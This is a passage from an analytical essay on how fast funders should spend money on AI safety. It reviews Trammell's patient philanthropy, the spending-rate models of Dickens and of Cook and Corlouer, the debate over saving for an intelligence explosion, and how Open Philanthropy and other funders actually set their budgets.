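If the patient foundation invests all $30 million instead, the impatient foundation spends its whole $70 million now, and $60 million is available for the later period. An invested dollar is then worth about 2.3 times as much to the patient foundation as a dollar spent now.

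The patient foundation should start spending once patient funders hold enough of the money. Trammell estimated that this might take about fifty years in a narrow field where patient and impatient funders start with equal funds, and suggested about a thousand years for a goal as broad as raising human consumption. He accepted that such a fund would probably fail, but thought waiting could still have the highest expected value because of the small chance of enormous success.

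All this assumes that the fund survives, that its managers keep to its purpose, and that good opportunities will still exist. In the example, a 57% chance that the later period never comes would be enough to make spending now better. Money earning 7% takes about ten years to double, so someone who expects transformative AI within five years should probably reject patient philanthropy for AI safety, even if they accept Trammell's reasoning.

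Under Trammell's theory, a patient funder should also spend when it finds a brief opportunity with unusually large long-term effects. He helped set up the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which began with $1 million and had a goal of raising $100 million, according to Inside Philanthropy (2021). He expected it to do the most good after a sharp rise in need or a fall in other funding.

### Dickens's model: never more than 5% a year

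Michael Dickens, who had already modelled the timing of donations, built a simple model to test whether early AI is a reason to spend faster. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety. AGI arrives on an unknown date, and humanity survives only if the funder has paid for enough research by then. The amount of research needed is also unknown. Both the date and the amount have log-normal distributions, which look like bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The funder decides once per decade how much to spend and invests the rest. If humanity survives, the funder can use any leftover money for other good purposes.

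If the median date for AGI is about 30 years away, the funder spends little at first and then at most about 3% of its capital a year. If the median is 100 years away, it spends nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. If the median is ten years away, it spends 5% a year in the first decade, then 1% to 2% if AGI still hasn't arrived.

The best spending rate is higher if AI arrives earlier, but it never exceeds 5%. Dickens presented this as a toy model and trusted the direction of the result more than the numbers.

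The spending rates are low largely because leftover money has value in the model. In an earlier version, the funder cared only about preventing extinction and spent far more each decade, sometimes everything. Dickens thought this made the question trivial, since money with no other use might as well go to safety.

But the version with leftover money also has a flaw. Its answer can depend on whether capital is measured in dollars or millions of dollars, because extinction scores zero and survival scores the logarithm of the remaining capital. Suppose a funder with $100 million could raise the chance of survival from 50% to 55% by spending $60 million instead of $30 million. With capital measured in millions, the expected score falls from 2.12 to 2.03, so the extra spending looks like a mistake. With capital measured in dollars, the score rises from 9.0 to 9.6. A funder using the model needs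 to say directly how bad extinction is compared with running out of money.

Dickens also treated the fund as labour. If recruiting enlarged the workforce by 20% a year and AGI arrived around 2050, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit until then. This is an extreme form of Ord's advice to do most meta-level work first. It's hard to believe that a movement could spend three decades recruiting people who never do any research.

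### Cook and Corlouer's model: 5% to 35% a year

Cook and Corlouer (2022) give the most detailed schedule in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They also imagine one funder with all the money for AI risk, but this funder buys both research (including technical knowledge and skilled researchers) and influence over the people who build AI, for example through personal contacts or policy.

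The model tracks three stocks, which change as follows with the authors' best guesses:

change in money = investment returns − research spending − influence spending

change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × research

change in influence = *c* × (influence spending)^0.2 × influence^0.3 − 0.25 × influence

Because the exponents on spending are small, returns within any one year diminish steeply. Doubling a year's research spending adds only 23% to that year's progress. Research becomes outdated at 3% a year, while influence has a half-life of under three years because developers gain and lose importance. Influence also makes further influence cheaper to buy, since people trust a group with a good reputation. Competition, however, reduces what spending buys. The factor *c* is 1 in 2015, falls to 0.6 by 2022, and eventually reaches 0.02, at which point the same spending buys a fiftieth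 of what it did in 2015.

Research and influence together determine preparedness, *S*. If AGI arrives when preparedness is *S*, the chance that things go well is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. Extra preparedness adds little to the chance of success when the world is very unready, a lot near *S*₀, and little again when success is almost assured. The constant *l* sets how steep the middle is. In the medium-difficulty case, the chance of success would have been 10% if AGI had arrived in 2022. The funder wants to maximise the average chance of success over all possible arrival dates, discounted by 2% a year for other disasters and anything else that might make its work irrelevant.

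A schedule is a pair of curves, one for spending on research and one for spending on influence. Cook and Corlouer looked for the best schedule with optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. Under the best schedule, moving a dollar from one year to another, or from research to influence, brings no gain. They had to search for this schedule numerically, and their method doesn't guarantee that the one it finds is the best.

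The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should spend each year up to 2030. The figure in brackets is how much this raises the chance of success compared with always spending 2% on research and 2% on influence.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
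| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5% (+2%) |

The gains are proportional, so a 39% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to about 28%. The spending rates for the hard cases are rough, and in other passages the rate for 2050 is 6.5% or 9%. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the AI risk community was spending at most 3% of its capital a year, which is below every spending rate in the table.

With early arrival, the funder spends fastest when safety is hard, because it has little time to reach the steep part of the curve. It spends slowest in the hard case if arrival is later, because it has time to build up its money first.

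The paper also varies the size of the fund, which connects the work to the FHI models. With the standard $4 billion, the discounted chance of success is about 32%. It falls to 9% with a tenth of the money and rises to 67% with ten times as much. Going from $2 billion to $4 billion adds about 10 percentage points, while each doubling between $40 million and $400 million adds only 1.4 points on average. Under logarithmic returns every doubling would add the same amount, but here a poorly funded field gains less from doubling than a moderately funded one, which gives a small fund a reason to save.

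### Why the two models disagree

Some of the gap comes from how the models value money left over after AGI. In Cook and Corlouer's model, leftover money is worth nothing to the funder, so the only reason to save is to spend more on safety later. Dickens's earlier version, which also gave leftover money no value, produced high spending too.

The models also differ on whether a funder who delays can catch up by spending quickly. Dickens assumed that money turns into research instantly at any scale. Under Cook and Corlouer's assumptions, spending ten units of money evenly over ten years produces about five times as much research as spending all ten in one year, before accounting for research that becomes outdated. Their funder therefore has to start early, because it can't catch up by spending faster later.

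The third reason is that Cook and Corlouer assumed the fund would grow by 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%. This makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because a funder who spends 12% of a fund growing at 20% is still saving. When they assumed lower growth, the best spending rate fell but stayed above what the community was spending.

The 20% assumption was risky because it was based partly on the community's estimated wealth of $32 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed the month after publication.

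Their highest rates also depend on the funder knowing roughly when AGI will come and how hard safety is. In an appendix simulation that treats nearly all the inputs as uncertain, the best constant rate is 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan is about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The simulation used few samples, and it allows some spending after a final warning, which probably lowers these rates. But they are much closer to Dickens's 5% than to 35%, and a funder unsure about all the inputs should give them more weight than the headline range.

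### Objections and replies

Trammell thought the post's general approach was on the right track for someone who could allocate the entire AI safety budget. But a funder that controls only part of the money is in a game with other funders, who may respond to what it does. It should spend quickly if the others spend too slowly, and save if they spend too quickly. Trammell modeled the problem as a game in his own work, which partly explains why he reached different conclusions.

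Cook replied that a single funder was a reasonable approximation, since people who fund work on AI risk share the goal of avoiding a catastrophe. This argument was more convincing in 2022, when a few large donors dominated the field, than it would be if thousands of AI company employees became donors.

Trammell also found mistakes that he thought made the numbers unreliable. One concerned the "fire alarm", an optional warning period in which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend some of its remaining money. The chance of success rose by 36% with a six-month warning and 10% of the money available, and by 56% with a one-year warning and 20% of the money available.

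The authors lowered the exponent on late research spending from 0.3 to 0.05 to make that spending less productive, but this works only when spending is above one unit. Measured in millions, $500 million gives 500^0.3 = 6.5 before the alarm and 500^0.05 = 1.4 after it. Measured in billions, the same sum gives 0.81 before and 0.97 after, so late spending appears more productive.

Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, and that the model avoids the reversal by counting in millions. He planned to use one exponent throughout and multiply late returns by a constant. His reply supports the main table more than the 36% and 56% figures, which depend on the late returns.

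Other readers thought much faster spending would do harm. One suggested that funders might get a reputation for wasting money, or might already be funding every project that seemed worthwhile. The model assumes an endless supply of projects that gradually get worse, so it can't represent a field where the good projects run out. Cook and Corlouer themselves considered how the model handles outside research its biggest weakness. The funder's spending schedule hardly matters if universities and AI companies do most of the research.

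The oddest result came from a second model, in which the funder holds a broad stock of money, skills and trust and can turn it into direct work that quickly loses its value. In every case tested, the heaviest spending begins after the most likely date for AGI. A reader asked whether this was a reason to reject the model.

The authors explained that the stock grows faster than the probability of AGI arriving falls. If the stock grows by 20% a year and the chance of AGI falls by 5% each year after the peak, waiting a year multiplies the product of the two by 1.2 × 0.95, or 1.14. Their distribution also peaks before its median, so AGI is more likely than not to arrive after its single most likely date. The explanation is sound if the stock keeps growing that fast, but at 3% growth, waiting would reduce the product. They acknowledged that a higher chance of AGI in the first few years would call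 for more spending at the start.

### Saving money to buy AI labour

In both models, safety spending stops being useful when AGI arrives. William MacAskill and Tom Davidson questioned this assumption in a 2026 Forethought podcast, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* An intelligence explosion might last for months or years, and they argue that large donors should spend most of their money during that period, when AI systems could do the work of human researchers.

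They think investments in AI could plausibly return 10 to 100 times the original sum. AI workers would also remove the hiring bottleneck that makes it hard for organisations to grow today. A donor who adapted quickly might find bargains while governments and large institutions were still working out what had changed.

Suppose, for example, that a $1 billion fund grows to $10 billion and AI makes research ten times cheaper. The fund could then buy 100 times as much research as it could now. Even with a 50% chance that the money comes too late or goes to waste, the expected amount of research is 50 times what the fund could buy now.

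Carol N (2026), writing for Manifund in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested large donors might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N put the figure at 30% to 50%. Over the remaining three and a half years, MacAskill's figure is 1.5% a year and Carol N's is 9% to 14%. This disagreement is about as wide as the one Dickens has with Cook and Corlouer.

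One of Carol N's arguments is that future donors already hold AI shares. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of philanthropic funding. If AI shares rise tenfold, the same donor could give $10 billion, but other donors might by then be giving $1 trillion a year. The donor's share of funding would fall from 50% to 1%. If impact depends on that share, waiting makes the donation one-fiftieth as valuable, which is the exact opposite of the earlier calculation.

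The right calculation depends on whether late work can replace early work. If both add to a single stock of research, as may be true of many experiments on AI systems, a late dollar that buys 100 times as much is better, however much others are spending. If each year has its own opportunities that later money can't buy, the donor's share of each year's spending matters more. Founding an organisation that officials will trust in 2029 is an example, because trust takes years to build however cheap labour becomes.

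MacAskill shares some of this concern. He worries that philanthropists might need to learn step by step from real-world experience, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. He and Davidson also discuss the risk that donors' values will change during a long period of saving, and suggest giving the money irrevocably to independent foundations with fixed constitutions. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who can usually still find good projects to fund today.

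The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment below Carol N's post, rejected the plan outright. He argued that by the time the saved money was available, humanity would either have lost or be winning with plenty of funding. He also objected that investing in AI would help speed it up. Carol N traced part of this disagreement to values. MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are, so he sees important uses for money even after the risk of extinction has passed.

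### Opportunities that expire

Elections are the clearest case of an opportunity that donors can't buy later. Carol N noted in August that Americans would spend about $20 billion on the 2026 elections and probably much more on the 2028 elections. A donor who was still saving in November 2026 can't influence who won then, and those winners will be in office if an intelligence explosion begins in 2028.

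Physical preparation is slow too, because even if AI could design a better factory, someone would still have to build and test it. Another commenter, Denkenberger, wanted donors to pay now for growing plants under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and for building pilot factories. Denkenberger expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise sharply as AGI approaches.

MacAskill had made a similar argument the year before in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025), which holds that people can't always leave problems to future AI systems, partly because some opportunities close early. So even on his view, before applying any overall spending rate, a donor needs to sort projects by whether they can wait. In the podcast, he favoured current spending that helps a donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. For example, a foundation could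 fund several small teams to automate parts of safety research now and keep a large reserve to expand the ones that succeed.

The reserve carries risks that neither schedule model includes. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent reported an AI-generated estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Another comment suggested that funding might be worth much less after a crash, which makes AI shares a better investment for this purpose than their volatility suggests. These shares would return the most when AI progress is fast and the need is urgent. But some crashes, such as one caused by a government seizing a company, could wipe out the reserve without making the danger less urgent.

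Gan's November 2026 model covers the timing of safety work during the takeoff, with computing power in place of money. An AI company divides its growing computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety research early in the takeoff cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The company loses little by committing the power before anyone knows which safety methods will work, unless the safety work also speeds up capabilities.

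Gan's results apply to a company's computing power, so they don't give a foundation a spending rate. But they suggest that money saved for AI labour should be ready when the takeoff begins, because safety knowledge bought early has longer to reduce the danger. A foundation whose wealth is in shares it can't yet sell could be unable to spend then, even if it had chosen the right year to start.

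## What funders of AI safety took from the models

A funder's decisions can match a model's conclusions even if the funder never read it, so the match alone is weak evidence of influence. Diminishing returns are standard economics, and anyone who starts funding a field of a few dozen people will probably think of recruiting more, whether or not they know Ord's essay. Stronger evidence would be a funder citing a model to explain a decision, paying for one, or hiring the people who built it. The most convincing evidence would be a change in spending that follows from a model and that nothing else easily explains.

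By these tests, FHI's people influenced funders much more than its formal models did. One funder paid for a model and another hired several people with FHI connections, but funders' published reasons for spending more on AI safety mostly come from other sources.

### A grant to model AI safety

In 2015 Elon Musk committed $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial. He said he did so because leading AI researchers had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calling for such work. FLI ran the programme and, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*, chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. It recommended $1.5 million for Nick Bostrom to set up a centre for AI strategy and $119,670 for Cotton-Barratt's project, "Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety".

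Cotton-Barratt proposed a fuller version of his comparison between early and late arrival. In the summary that Kumar reprints, he promised to take probabilities for AI's arrival from existing forecasts and to ask experts for other inputs. He would also measure nearsightedness by checking how well people in the past had predicted what would help against problems they saw coming. He would combine these into a joint probability distribution, then recommend what the AI safety community should fund and what it should ask of policy makers. The historical study would have been especially useful because Ord's tenfold discount on early research was a guess.

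The results FLI listed in September 2016 were modest. Cotton-Barratt had presented ideas at a one-day workshop in Oxford, and had decided that the model should separate futures in which a single actor uses AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else from futures in which no one does. With Ord and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, he had also written three research outlines for Bostrom's new centre, on how many powers would control advanced AI, how fast it would improve, and which directions of AI research were riskiest. The list includes neither the joint distribution nor the historical study.

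Max Dalton's model of progress on safety problems was meant to help answer questions such as whether a donor should fund technical or strategy research. Kumar reports that it worked best for technical projects, where researchers can see whether a new method makes a system behave more safely. Nobody had a comparable measure for strategy or ethics. A donor would therefore have had a reasonable estimate for technical research but very little for strategy research.

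The whole field spent about $6.6 million in 2016, so the project would have paid for its grant if its advice had made one year's spending just 2% more effective. But the Future of Life Institute (FLI) named no later grant that followed from the work. Its interview with Cotton-Barratt, *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, ends by inviting readers to apply to FLI's 2018 grants competition, but doesn't connect the competition's priorities to his results.

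In the same round, FLI also funded a different quantitative approach. Seth Baum received a grant to map the ways people might build superintelligent AI, using fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of events that could lead to a disaster. He also planned to calculate how much various actions would help. FLI seems to have wanted quantitative advice in general rather than FHI's approach in particular.

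### Counting the money

Seb Farquhar's contribution was simpler and probably more useful. He added up spending on AI safety, which anyone trying to quantify the field's neglectedness needs to know. In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), he reported spending of $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. FHI and MIRI spent almost all of the 2014 total. Two years later, more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

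Farquhar recommended more work on strategy, outreach and policy, and suggested a master's or PhD course to train people for it. He argued from gaps he could see, such as poor communication between research teams and a lack of guidance for policy makers. Budgets for AI strategy had also grown by only about 20% in 2016, while the field as a whole doubled. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, doubling annual spending halves the value of the next dollar, while 20% growth lowers it by only a sixth. By this calculation, which Farquhar didn't do, strategy became about 1.7 times as attractive as it had been, relative to work whose budget had doubled.

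He also acknowledged that spending is a poor measure of how much research gets done. He assumed that a safety researcher at an AI company cost $300,000 a year, including computing. Someone who left a low-paid nonprofit job for OpenAI could therefore raise the field's recorded spending by about ten times their old cost without doing any more research. Several important researchers made moves like this in 2016. A funder who put Farquhar's totals straight into the formula would have overestimated how fast the field was becoming crowded.

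### From FHI to Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety for most of the field's history. It began as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started.

Open Philanthropy hired several people with FHI connections. The philosopher Nick Beckstead worked at FHI before joining GiveWell. Daniel Dewey, who worked on Open Philanthropy's early AI grants, had been at FHI and the Future of Life Institute. Snyder-Beattie, who wrote the research outlines with Ord and Cotton-Barratt, joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and now runs its biosecurity work.

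Beckstead's 2015 post *Differential technological development* is the closest thing to an FHI model in GiveWell's early work. He asked whether faster progress in AI would raise or lower the risk of human extinction. Earlier AI would leave less time to prepare for it, but if it went well, it might protect humanity from other dangers sooner.

Beckstead took his numbers from a survey at a 2008 FHI conference. The median participant put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 19%, with 5 percentage points of that coming from AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safe AI would end the non-AI risks. Under these assumptions, AI arriving a year sooner would remove about 0.16 points of non-AI risk.

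Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a lost year of preparation adds to the risk from AI. If 20 more years of research would halve that risk, from 5% to 2.5%, each lost year adds an average of 0.125 percentage points, and faster progress makes humanity slightly safer. If ten years of research would be enough to halve it, each lost year adds 0.25 points, and faster progress makes humanity less safe. Beckstead concluded that the overall effect was unclear, and he had little confidence in the survey's estimates.

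Cotton-Barratt's work seems like it could have helped here. Beckstead wrote that he could think of no simple and reasonable way to model how much the risk from AI would rise if it came sooner, and he didn't know whether preparation had increasing or diminishing returns. The logarithmic model had offered a simple answer the year before. If each doubling of safety work lowers the risk from AI by 1 point, and a year's speed-up means losing a tenth of all the work that would otherwise be done, the loss adds about 0.15 points of risk, almost exactly what the speed-up saves. According to the acknowledgements, Cotton-Barratt and Ord both read a draft, but the published post still has no returns curve. Beckstead may have thought the logarithmic assumption too speculative to rely on, which would have been a fair judgment.

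Dewey's later work for Open Philanthropy is closer to Ord's advice. In *Potential risks from advanced AI*, a talk to an effective altruism audience, Dewey said that growing the field might be the wrong strategy but at least gave funders something to measure. Ord had a more detailed argument for growth, but any grantmaker might give Dewey's reason.

### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI

Open Philanthropy's three criteria for causes predate Cotton-Barratt's formula, and it still applied them informally when it entered AI safety.

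Open Philanthropy's 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says the organization first looked into the subject because the stakes might be very high and few philanthropists seemed interested. The report puts FHI's and MIRI's budgets at about $1 million a year each. Open Philanthropy's staff then paused their investigation until they could attend an FLI conference in January 2015. Before the conference, they had been puzzled that mainstream computer scientists paid so little attention to the arguments. FLI's open letter, signed by many well-known people, partly settled their doubts.

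The report lists about thirty sources, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a survey he ran of when experts expected human-level AI, so FHI influenced the decision. None of the sources is by Ord or Cotton-Barratt.

Even so, the report contains a version of Ord's argument about nearsightedness. It argues that because the largest risks were probably decades away, other people might do the most important work later, when they understood the problem better, and make early efforts redundant. But it adds that AI might come sooner than expected and that a field takes years to mature. These are also among Ord's reasons for some early work, but a footnote credits a conversation with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese technology company Baidu and a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. Amodei could have got the idea from Ord, or, since it isn't obscure, both could have reached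 it independently.

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, made AI a priority for senior staff. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotton-Barratt had also drawn the line between AI-soon and AI-later at 20 years. Karnofsky chose that period because philanthropy often takes decades to pay off, which makes even 20 years urgent for a philanthropist. He added that if there were no real chance of transformative AI in that time, he would still have funded the cause, but at a lower priority.

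His biggest doubt had been tractability. He had given weight to the argument that AI would change so much that technical work done in 2016 would be irrelevant. A real chance of AI within 20 years weakened this argument, since the technology would have less time to change. Conversations with researchers also persuaded him that some technical problems were worth working on regardless of when AI arrived. He had also looked for critics. His team had asked to speak to 35 AI researchers, mostly people it didn't already know well. By then 25 had agreed, and fewer were strongly sceptical than he had expected.

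Karnofsky preferred work that would be useful in many possible futures, and above all wanted more technically skilled people thinking about the risks. Cotton-Barratt, by contrast, leaned towards separate plans for early and late arrival of AI. Karnofsky's approach loses little if most kinds of safety work are about equally useful in both cases. It loses more if the best projects for early arrival would be useless for late arrival, as Cotton-Barratt thought some might be.

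In *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that philanthropy depends on many judgment calls, and that Open Philanthropy had deliberately given its leaders and programme officers a lot of weight in making them. He didn't present the decision as the result of a calculation. An outside account, the 2016 article *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, gives FLI part of the credit for persuading him. The same article, as reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, puts Open Philanthropy's total giving on AI risk at around $7.5 million by October 2016, including $5.5 million for a new centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook.

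Over the next decade, Open Philanthropy's grants roughly followed the order of work that Ord had recommended, beginning with training programmes and young research centres. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, which trains people for AI safety research. The first group had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and the programme now takes around 100 people at a time. But in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger says the early emphasis on training came about because the field was so small. There weren't enough skilled people to fund, and nobody was sure what they should do. A funder in that position would have had to start by training people even if Ord had never written about it.

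### The last dollar

Berger writes that Coefficient Giving has historically tried to make the last dollar in each area do equal good, as the FHI models imply it should. He calls this a "marginalist" mode. In early 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst there, was trying to estimate how much existential risk the "last long-termist dollar" could remove. She meant the least effective dollar that the funder would eventually spend on improving the long-run future. The question resembles Cotton-Barratt's work, but it is also standard economics, so it may not have come from him.

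In practice, Open Philanthropy found its margin by looking at past grants. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 removed a major source of donations, and Moskovitz's shares in Meta had lost value. Open Philanthropy paused its longtermist grants. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, its staff then ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months and estimated how much they could afford to spend each year over the next 20 to 50 years. With a ranked list and a budget, a funder can work down the list until the money runs out, and the last grant it can afford sets the standard for new proposals. The funder doesn't have to assume that returns are logarithmic, because the list shows how quickly the grants get worse.

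The exercise also implied a spending rate. A fund that earns 5% a year and makes equal annual payments until it runs out pays out 8% of its original capital each year if it lasts 20 years, and 5.5% if it lasts 50. Those rates are close to what the more cautious published models recommend. The review still led to a higher bar for grants, a few months after Cook and Corlouer had argued that the community was spending too slowly. The loss of so much money is enough to explain the decision.

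In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), Open Philanthropy claimed that it could typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. Some good projects, such as conservative groups working on AI policy, don't suit Good Ventures. Others need a particular kind of donor. A European policy group, for example, has more influence if its money visibly comes from Europeans. New donors might also notice things that a dominant funder has missed. The field as a whole was also short of money, with climate philanthropy getting about 20 times as much.

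Only the first three reasons can explain why an outside donor's next dollar would do more good than Good Ventures' own. A general shortage of money can't explain this gap, because it makes everyone's next dollar more valuable, including Good Ventures'. If returns are logarithmic, funding for the projects Good Ventures leaves out would have to grow two- to fivefold to close a gap of 2 to 5 times.

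Many groups also want most of their money to come from other donors, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give them one more dollar. This less than doubles the donor's impact, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar elsewhere. Suppose a dollar does 1.5 units of good at the group and 1 unit at Good Ventures' marginal grant. The two dollars together do 3 units of good, and Good Ventures gives up 1 unit elsewhere, so the outside dollar adds 2 units. If the group were only as good as the marginal grant, the match would add nothing.

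Open Philanthropy didn't publish the calculation behind its range, and it had an interest in attracting donors to its advisory service. The claim is believable because no single foundation can fund everything well, but the 5 is only an estimate.

Berger now wants to focus less on the margin. He writes that many of the funder's best grants were far above its bar, and existed only because its staff had recruited a founder or had practically set up the organisation themselves. The FHI models take the available projects as given, so they can't be used to work out how much staff time should go into creating new ones. Berger still thinks the older method has the advantage of keeping funders open to good ideas that don't fit their own strategy.

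### Why public estimates are rare

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone published cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities. He wanted even rough estimates of, for example, how much giving $10 million to a particular organisation would reduce extinction risk, but hardly anyone published them.

Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and used to work at GiveWell, gave several reasons. The first was that the field changes too fast. A research method can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, can rely on studies that take many years. She remembered one that took eight years from start to publication, about two and a half times as long as ChatGPT had existed. She also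 thought few small and medium-sized donors would change their giving in response to the estimates. Her last reason was that comparing AI safety with GiveWell's charities raises hard questions about ethics and the far future.

The last problem matters less to a donor who has settled on existential risk, because the value of the future cancels out. Her point about speed is much harder to answer. The ratio of the probabilities of early and late arrival changed about fortyfold between the FHI estimates of 2015 and the AI Futures Project's recent forecast. A published ranking could be out of date before many donors had read it. This is a much stronger reason to publish the model with its inputs exposed, so that people can change them, than to have no model.

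In the same discussion, Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of neural networks, similarly suggested that an estimate might be useful if it started from stated assumptions and gave the effect of an extra million dollars if they were true. Michael Dickens agreed that different guesses about the inputs would radically change the results, but still thought people in AI safety should quantify their beliefs more.

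Funders also have little incentive to publish their analyses, according to Austin, who works at the grantmaking platform Manifund. Open Philanthropy and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy can show theirs to their own donors, so publishing them would bring in little extra money, and it could offend people in a small field where everyone knows one another. He compared AI safety to early-stage investing, where backers bet on unproven teams with little data. Manifund itself later published one cost-effectiveness analysis, of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety.

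At least one public tool came directly from the FHI models. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* introduced an online calculator based on the method in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report. Users estimate the total existential risk from AI, the eventual size of the safety community, and the share of bad outcomes that doubling the community would prevent. If they enter a 10% risk, a community of 1,000 people, and a tenth of bad outcomes prevented, doubling the community lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, so one more person lowers it by roughly 1 in 100,000.

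The tool's creators suggested comparing the answer with 1 in 10 billion, because fewer than 10 billion people share humanity's influence over the future. Almost anyone who takes AI risk seriously will get an answer above this very low threshold, so the comparison can rule out a career in AI safety but can't show that it is the best choice. One reader complained that the tool had replaced one number they couldn't estimate with two others. Another objected that it didn't account for people who join early being worth more than people who join late. The tool was made for people choosing careers, and it provides little evidence about what foundations did.

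### Other funders' methods

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives away much of his money, comes closest to using diminishing returns in its daily work. Its recommenders draw a curve for each applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do at each grant size. A computer program then uses the curves to suggest how to divide the money.

A recommender could draw the 1/*z* curve from Cotton-Barratt's model, but the method doesn't require it. The curves come from each recommender's judgment of what an organisation could do with more money. They describe one grantee's budget, while Cotton-Barratt's model describes a whole problem or field. The curve for an organisation that needs $300,000 to hire two people may be nearly flat up to that amount and then drop sharply. The method shares only ordinary economics with the FHI models, which isn't good evidence that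 it was derived from them.

The Patient Philanthropy Fund, run by the charity Founders Pledge, can be traced more clearly to Trammell's argument about impatient funders than to Cotton-Barratt's 2014 rule for when a sole funder should save its money, which rests on different reasoning. The fund isn't specifically for AI safety.

Longview Philanthropy uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises donors on AI safety, according to an employee who replied to Trazzi. Outsiders can't tell what assumptions about returns went into these estimates without seeing them.

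### What explains the growth in spending

If the models changed what funders do, the effect might show up in their budgets. The table gives Coefficient Giving's reported commitments in millions of dollars. The figures for technical safety alone are from Berger's letter.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000 expected |
| Technical AI safety alone | 46 | 157 | |
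| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | Over 150 by September |

Part of the growth in AI safety funding came from a rise in the funder's total giving, which grew by a little over 50% in 2025. If AI safety funding had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about $250 million, so the rise in total giving doesn't explain around $100 million of the increase.

Biosecurity grew just as fast as AI safety in 2025, which suggests that the other explanation isn't a theory specific to AI research. AI progress could still explain the growth in both. By 2025, leading AI systems were outperforming human experts on some virology tasks that could help someone create a dangerous pathogen, so better AI made both causes more urgent.

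The largest proportional rise was in technical safety, where giving more than tripled. Berger explains that more capable AI models had made safety experiments more productive. The field was now limited by money and talent rather than by a lack of useful lines of research. In Ord's terms, nearsightedness had decreased because researchers could now study systems similar to the ones they worried about. The timing also fits Ord's schedule, in which the decade of extra meta-level work ended in 2024. But Open Philanthropy says it responded to progress in AI and admits it responded late, whereas a funder following Ord's essay would have been watching for this change.

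The other reason the funder gives is that many experts, including the head of its AI and biosecurity grants, had come to expect transformative AI sooner. In 2025 Zabel started a team to work out what to do if such AI arrives within a few years, while the other AI teams continue to plan for a range of dates.

This is very close to what Cotton-Barratt recommended, but his recommendation probably wasn't the cause, given the timing. With the FHI medians, his direct-value model favoured extra work on early arrival even though early arrival looked unlikely. A funder who accepted that result would have set up such a team around 2015. Open Philanthropy did it ten years later, when many people thought early arrival was likely.

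*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a critical post that invites corrections, claims that Oxford's ideas did influence funding, and for the worse. In its account, Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford expected AI too late and underestimated the danger, and these beliefs determined where the money went. Its main example is a forecast that Cotra published in 2020, but that forecast was Open Philanthropy's own work and has little to do with the FHI models. If long timelines did make funders complacent, those funders ignored the most distinctive result in Cotton-Barratt's report.

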